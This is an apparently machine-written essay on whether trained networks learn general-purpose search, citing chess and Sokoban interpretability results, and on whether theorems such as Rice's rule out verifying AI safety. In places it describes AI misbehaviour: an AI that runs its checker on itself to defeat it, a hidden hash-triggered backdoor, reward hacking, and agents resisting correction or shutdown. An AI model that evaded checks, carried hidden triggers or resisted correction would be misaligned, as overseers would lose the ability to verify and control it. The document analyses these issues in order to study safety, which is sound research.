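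Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent works with a network that does a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov's rough example is 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions. Search uses computation that the network could have used for something else. In the example of the 1,000 towns, a network with enough room for all 999,000 routes might do better to memorise them.

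This objection is strong when the tasks are few enough to memorise, but weaker when they vary so much that no network could store all the answers, which is the case Wentworth had in mind. Vendrov himself allowed that training might still produce search where there are few regularities to exploit, such as in randomly generated mazes.

He also doubted that gradient descent favours short descriptions at all. Training usually penalises large parameters, but a network with small parameters doesn't necessarily have a short description. If most of the parameters in GPT-3, a language model from 2020, were free to vary, he would have expected people to shrink it by a factor of 10 to 100. Its performance dropped dramatically when it was shrunk by more than a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a solution which leaves half the parameters free is already a very large target. In our tiny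 network, it would include $10^{50}$ settings. Bushnaq also had some mathematics suggesting that small parameters and simple functions go together, but he had not shown that this kind of simplicity is the same as a short description.

Vendrov accepted that general methods for making heuristics were a strong argument for search, and said Wentworth's post had substantially changed his mind. But he thought the point about subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same process again by feeding their results back in. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, pass each input through their layers only once.

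That objection has become much weaker since 2022, because language models now write out long chains of reasoning and read them back. If each token takes 50 steps, a chain of 10,000 tokens allows half a million steps in a row. A model can write down a subproblem, solve it and go back to the main problem, which is the kind of recursion Wentworth described. But this search happens partly in the text, so it doesn't show that the network contains a separate search process.

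### Unfamiliar situations and direct solutions

Thane Ruthenis gave a reason, independent of compactness, to expect trained systems to search. Agents in the real world often face situations they have never met, so they can't have memorised the right response. If failure is fatal, selection will favour agents that can work out a response on the spot. Ruthenis noted that AI developers already do something similar when they avoid repeating training examples. Wentworth agreed that he had missed this point and called it very important.

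But this pressure can improve performance only where a better response is feasible. No matter how many new hashes a network is trained on, it won't learn to invert them if the hash function is really one-way.

Oliver Sourbut objected that Wentworth's definition includes fitting a line by inverting a matrix, and this objection affects what would count as evidence of search. In Sourbut's description, a person solving such a problem might notice what kind of problem it is, recall the standard method, judge that it will work and apply it. He would call the whole procedure search even though the person considered only one proposal, because someone with good enough heuristics may not need a second. A network could therefore be capable of search in Sourbut's sense and show little sign of it on familiar problems.

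Vendrov wanted to restrict the word "search" to processes that evaluate many candidates. Wentworth answered that the argument depends on whether a process solves problems in general, and that his definition excludes methods that work for only a few kinds of problem. So evidence that a network considers future moves supports part of Wentworth's conclusion, but we also need to know how many different goals the network can pursue.

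### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess programs like AlphaZero combine a neural network that suggests moves with a separate search program that explores what happens after them. Vendrov was unsure, but he expected that AlphaZero's network on its own was not searching.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested a network of the same kind from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. They switched off the search program, so the network had to choose its move in a single pass through its 15 layers. They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker version did not, because these were less likely to be solvable by simple rules of thumb.

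In each puzzle, the researchers replaced the network's internal information about one square, where the player's second move would land after the opponent's reply, with information from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, this reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Replacing the information about most other squares had much less effect. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to read the player's second move from inside the network. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same method on a network with random parameters.

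This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position. Vendrov's expectation now seems doubtful, at least for difficult positions.

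But the network doesn't always play the move that its look-ahead supports. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, it would have chosen the correct move if it had stopped at an earlier layer, but its final output was wrong, even though the look-ahead worked normally. The later layers tended to replace sacrifices and other aggressive moves with safer ones.

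Sandmann and colleagues then altered the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved. A preference for safety probably helps in most games, so it looks like a useful heuristic that sometimes overrides a better answer.

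### Plans in a Sokoban network

The clearest evidence of internal planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error, without being given a planning algorithm or a model of how the game works.

Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal state, whether it would push a box off each square and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from the boxes to the targets, and the routes improved when the network had extra time before its first move. To check that the network used these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the internal plan to favour the long route. The network followed the altered plan in 90–99%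 of attempts when they changed its own path, and in 56–81% when they changed a box's path. Alterations based on random directions succeeded only 4–34% of the time.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm in a similar network:

- The network starts paths at the boxes and at the targets, and extends both until they meet.
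- When a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another path take over.
- When two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The network stores these paths in 59 of its 96 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. Erasing what those 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues also got the network to solve a 40 × 40 level by strengthening the connections that extend paths, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

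Sokoban with no limit on board size is PSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time method can solve every level unless P = PSPACE. The network still learned a planning method that works on many levels. Its heuristics also fit Wentworth's description quite well. The connections that extend a path encode how boxes move, a fact about the environment, and they work wherever the targets are. But the network has only had one type of goal, getting the boxes onto the targets, and it can't be asked to do something else, such as trap a box in a corner.

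The chess network is harder to classify. Jenner and colleagues found 78 components that follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks, which could help with almost any goal on a chessboard. The late preference for safe moves is more specific to winning ordinary games.

Both networks learned games in which looking ahead helps, so they are weak evidence of how often training produces search elsewhere. Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and others in which networks did arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general algorithm. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that transformers can learn to search from rewards, under certain assumptions about the tasks. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

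### What learned optimisers can and can't do

Hubinger and colleagues worried that a learned optimiser might pursue a different goal from the one its developers intended. Taufeeque and colleagues say their network establishes that some learned optimisers act as agents, because it plans internally and has learned its own way of valuing moves. In training, the network lost 0.1 points for every step, but it ignores length when it values paths. It usually prefers shorter paths anyway, because they connect first. The difference is harmless here, but it shows that a network can do well in training without representing the training objective exactly.

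Unless P = NP, no learned optimiser that runs in polynomial time can exactly maximise every goal. Training does computation in advance, but Karp and Lipton's theorem gives a reason to doubt that this could overcome the limit in a network of manageable size.

The limits still allow most of what people hope or fear from learned optimisers. A system could be retargetable over nearly all the goals that matter in an office, such as scheduling meetings and moving money, and still be useless at inverting hashes. It wouldn't need the best possible plan for any of those goals. If it had the wrong goal, a plan 5% worse than the best could do almost as much harm.

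The limits count against the idea that a system that discovers search during training will then be equally good at everything. Wentworth thought capabilities might rise rapidly once a system learned general-purpose search, especially if it had already learned many general heuristics. The heuristics matter because without suitable ones for a type of problem, the new search process would be too slow to use on it.

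### Changing the target of a search

If a trained system does contain a retargetable search process, we might be able to align the system by changing the target. Wentworth proposed finding the search process and the system's internal concept for what we want it to pursue, such as the user's intentions. We would then connect the two, so that the search looks for plans that score well on that concept.

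This would remove the inner alignment problem, the problem of making sure that a trained system pursues the goal its developers chose. The developers would still have to choose a good goal, and Wentworth didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence. The method also needs much better tools for reading networks than exist today.

The Sokoban experiments are an encouraging start, because researchers found a plan inside a network, changed it and got the behaviour they wanted. But they changed only the route and kept the level's goal the same. The chess results suggest a further difficulty. If later parts of a system can override its search, the system might not follow the right plan even if a retargeted search finds it.

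Computational limits affect the proposal mainly through heuristics. Shah objected that if the system's search resembles A*, we would have to change its heuristics along with its goal. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program whose heuristics are only for winning. If we wanted it to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its methods of judging positions and its endgame tables would be useless. As stated, that goal is already met at the start of the game, since a player begins with eight pawns and can never have more. But the objection would stand if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible until move 40.

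Wentworth replied that relaxation can produce new heuristics for a new goal and that many existing ones would carry over. He also pictured a system that calls its search process many times on subproblems. We would change only the outermost goal and let the system keep choosing its own subgoals. Shah found this design plausible and saw no strong reason retargeting would fail on it, but he still expected real systems to be more closely adapted to their training.

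Retargeting would probably work less well the more the new goal differs from the old one. Someone who redirects a delivery planner from speed to fuel economy can keep most of its knowledge of roads and vans. A goal like "promote human values" may require judgements that the system has never practised. The commenter who raised Stockfish compared retargeted systems to people, who could devote themselves to making large cubes of iron but are much better at seeking status. He feared that such systems would lose out to rivals with specialised heuristics, and that the gap could be much larger than a factor of ten. Another reader expected less competition and thought that an inefficient system with the right goal could still do well enough.

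Developers could avoid some of this loss by reading the target of the search early in training. If the target was wrong, they could change the training and start again, so that the system built up its heuristics while pursuing the right goal. Retraining a large model is expensive, but they might be able to identify the target before finishing a training run.

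## Do the same limits make it impossible to check that an AI is safe?

Developers who change the target of a system's search or retrain the whole system will want to check the result before relying on it. Several researchers have used worst-case theorems to argue that no general check can exist. The most common argument rests on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

### Rice's theorem

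Rice's theorem is about what programs do. It covers properties such as printing "yes" on some input, which two programs that always give the same outputs either both have or both lack. It doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines. Rice proved that if some programs have a certain behavioral property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

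It seems that no algorithm can check every program for safety. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever send the command "delete everything". For any program p, we could write an agent that runs p privately, ignores its output, and sends the command if p ever stops. The agent is unsafe exactly when p stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses this argument to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever resist correction or shutdown.

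Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume a perfect judge, a program that takes an AI's input and output and approves or rejects the output. Even with such a judge, no procedure can decide for every AI whether the judge would approve all of that AI's outputs. They also use diagonalisation to describe an AI that defeats a particular checker. The AI runs its own copy of the checker on itself and misbehaves if the result is "safe".

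### Every program and one program

Rice's theorem implies that every checker fails on some program, but not that every checker fails on the same program. Melo and colleagues describe an AI that contains a checker and causes it to fail, but a different checker could classify that AI correctly. Fox (2024) stresses in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem rules out a method that works for all programs and leaves open what we can decide about a particular one.

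For example, suppose a program sends a reminder to each of 1,000 customers in turn and then stops. If sending one reminder always finishes, the program halts after 1,000 rounds. That one-line proof works even though halting is undecidable in general. A program that searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture is harder to analyze, because it halts only if the conjecture is false.

We can turn the easy case into a checker. It accepts a program if every loop has a fixed bound and no part of the program calls itself, and returns "unknown" otherwise. This checker always finishes and never accepts a program that runs forever. It returns "unknown" for many programs that do halt, but the developer can then rewrite the program.

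Undecidability does affect some individual programs. For any fixed proof system that proves only true statements, some programs run forever but the system cannot prove that they do. Otherwise we could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching for a proof that it never stops. Some safe AIs therefore have no proof of safety in that system, but developers don't have to build those.

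Fox also argues that Rice's theorem does not apply to properties that include a limit on time or memory. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would hardly count as intelligent, even if its answers matched those of a fast one. Fox therefore rejects a 2021 argument by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, who used the theorem to conclude that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent. But a property can be undecidable even if Rice's theorem does not apply to it. For example, "has an even number of characters and never deletes everything" depends partly on a program's text, but anyone who could decide it could also decide whether any program is safe from deleting everything, by first adding a space if the program has an odd number of characters.

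### Building from parts with proofs

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build safety in from the start instead of trying to prove afterwards that an arbitrary AI is safe. Developers would begin with a few parts that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. They could build an unlimited number of systems this way, each with a proof that it has the property.

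The method works well for halting. Each layer of a standard neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the whole network always finishes. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never stop, but a cap on the number of tokens fixes that. If a larger program calls the model repeatedly, as in an AI agent, that loop needs a cap too.

Their claim that guaranteed halting also makes alignment decidable is too strong. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program p for n steps, and send "delete everything" if p has stopped by then. This program always finishes, but it misbehaves on some input exactly when p halts, so a general checker would have to solve the halting problem. We also need to limit the length of the input, so that a checker can in principle try every input.

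Checking every possible prompt is hopeless for a large language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Finding a bad input by any method is NP-hard in general. We can build a network that takes values for the variables of a logical formula and misbehaves exactly when they satisfy it, so a method that found a bad input for every such network whenever one existed would solve SAT. As with SAT, some methods may still work on many networks of practical interest, especially those designed to be easy to check.

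To build a large network from proven parts, we would need a property that makes sense for a single layer and that makes the whole network safe if every layer has it. Halting carries over from the layers to the network in this way, and so do simple limits on outputs. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. A final step can keep every estimate between 0 and 1, whatever the rest of the network does. But that doesn't make the estimate right, and nobody knows what would make a single layer harmless.

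Their more practical suggestion is to run the judge on each output and replace any that it rejects with a safe default. The combined system then satisfies the judge by construction, even if the network inside it is impossible to analyse. This takes advantage of the gap between checking and finding, since the judge has to assess only the output in front of it. For a large model, the guarantee would depend on four things:

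- The judge has to capture what people want, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty.
- It has to finish quickly enough to run on every output.
- A safe default has to exist. Doing nothing is usually safe for a chatbot but may not be for a car on a motorway.
- The judge has to see enough context. A thousand small payments might each look harmless but together empty an account.

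### Checking for a limited time

Nayebi lists three ways to deal with undecidability: restrict the kinds of agent that people build, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. He favours the last two because he thinks people are unlikely to accept the restrictions.

He also states that an efficient randomised test can decide whether an agent has zero chance of misbehaving within a limited number of steps. As worded, this can't be right unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. Suppose the environment sends the agent random values for a formula's variables, and the agent misbehaves only if they satisfy the formula. The agent's chance of misbehaving is zero exactly when the formula has no solution. If the formula has 100 variables and one solution, the chance is $2^{-100}$, and no feasible number of trial runs would reveal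 the misbehaviour.

Trial runs can support a weaker claim. If an agent behaves well in 3,000 independent runs, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs under the same conditions. This is useful if occasional failures are tolerable, but we learn almost nothing from it about a failure that happens once in a billion runs.

### Can a system certify its own generality?

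Majumdar applies Rice's theorem to generality instead of safety. His definition of AGI depends only on behaviour, and some systems meet it while others don't. He concludes that no system can certify its own generality with a procedure that is both sound (it never passes a system that falls short) and complete (it never fails one that qualifies). Plans for AI to improve itself repeatedly would then be "ill-posed" if each version had to certify the next.

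The proof depends on two assumptions that don't hold here. Rice's theorem covers all programs, including ones that run forever, but Majumdar's agents have to stay within a fixed budget. Suppose the tasks are 1,000 shipping jobs with ten minutes for each. A tester can run a deterministic planner on all of them in a week and count the successes, so the question is decidable. Majumdar also limits the certifier's budget, and a planner with only ten minutes couldn't run a week of tests on itself, but that is a limit on computing time and doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

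The other assumption is that the procedure must give the right answer for every agent, whereas a system certifying itself needs the right answer only for itself. A system that designs its own successor can choose a design it can check, or keep whichever version scores better on a test. Majumdar accepts that a system may improve its performance on tests in this way. His theorem therefore rules out a universal certifier for programs without a time limit, but not repeated self-improvement.

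### The cost of agreeing on values

A judge or a test is useful only if it reflects what people want. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies how much people and AI systems have to communicate to agree on what people want. The $N$ participants consider $M$ objectives, such as honesty and privacy. Each objective gives every possible situation a score between 0 and 1. The participants agree if, for every objective, the scores they expect differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability greater than $1-\delta$.

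Nayebi assumes that all the participants are rational and cooperative and have unlimited computing power. Even so, he states that for some objectives they must exchange at least

$$\Omega\left(MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)\right)$$

bits, where $\Omega$ means "at least some fixed multiple of". The proof is in an earlier version, Nayebi (2025), *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. Each participant has a random number that the others can't see, and the score depends on the total. A message of $t$ bits can distinguish only $2^t$ cases, so the recipient can't usually estimate the sender's number to within 1% from fewer than about six bits. Each objective has its own unrelated numbers, so the participants have to start again for each one.

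The factor of $N^2$ looks too high. The proof adds up the bits that every pair needs, but one message can serve several pairs. Ten participants make 45 pairs, but nine of them could send their numbers to the tenth, who could add them up and send each of them the total. That takes 18 messages, a number that grows in proportion to $N$.

The dependence on $M$ matters more, but it is mild for any list of objectives that people could write down. Under this bound, one person and one AI with 1,000 objectives would need about 6,000 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. The number of bits becomes prohibitive only with an astronomical number of unrelated objectives, such as one for each of the $2^{100}$ combinations of 100 yes-or-no facts. Nayebi infers that encoding all human values is intractable, and recommends agreeing on a small set. But human values are probably related. For example, someone who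 knows that a customer objects to lies about prices can guess what she thinks of lies about delivery dates.

Nayebi also proves that the participants can always reach agreement, so his result is about cost and not impossibility. His method needs at most about

$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages, leaving out a constant factor, where $D$ is the number of possible situations. This can be enormous, since 100 yes-or-no facts give $2^{100}$ situations. With limited computing power, his bound is far worse. Even for two participants, one objective and very loose tolerances, it is a number with trillions of digits. But this is an upper bound for one method, so it doesn't show that agreement has to take so long.

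Nayebi does prove a lower bound for methods that learn about one another's beliefs by random sampling. If two participants disagree only about something with a one-in-a-million probability, they may need about a million samples to notice. From this he concludes that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the way people score it, is "globally inevitable". The bound doesn't apply to people who can create the rare situation deliberately, just as a company can test its fire alarm without waiting for a fire. Nayebi similarly advises overseers to concentrate on the situations that matter most for safety.

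### Why safety is a stricter test than capability

The argument that complexity will keep AI weak has the same form as the argument from Rice's theorem. Both go from a theorem about solving every case to a claim about the cases we care about. Anyone who thinks NP-hardness is no obstacle to a superhuman planner can't consistently treat it as proof that nobody could verify one.

But worst cases matter more for safety. A planner that fails on 5% of jobs may be worth using, while one that empties the company's accounts on one job in a million may not be. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) assumes that an agent counts as safe only if someone has proved that it won't cause catastrophic harm on any possible input, and good average results can't prove that.

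An opponent may also be looking for the worst case. Suppose someone hides a rule in an AI that makes it misbehave when an input has a particular 256-bit hash. Testers who don't know the input have no feasible way to find it, even if they can read the hash in the code. In a large trained network, they might not notice the rule at all.

Developers can choose to build programs that are easy to check, unlike a shipping office, which has to plan whatever deliveries its customers need. They lose much of this advantage when they train a large network, because training rewards performance, not ease of proof. But they can still require the most dangerous actions to be approved by a program small enough to prove correct. For example, a program can check the signature on each payment even if nobody can analyse the AI that requests it.
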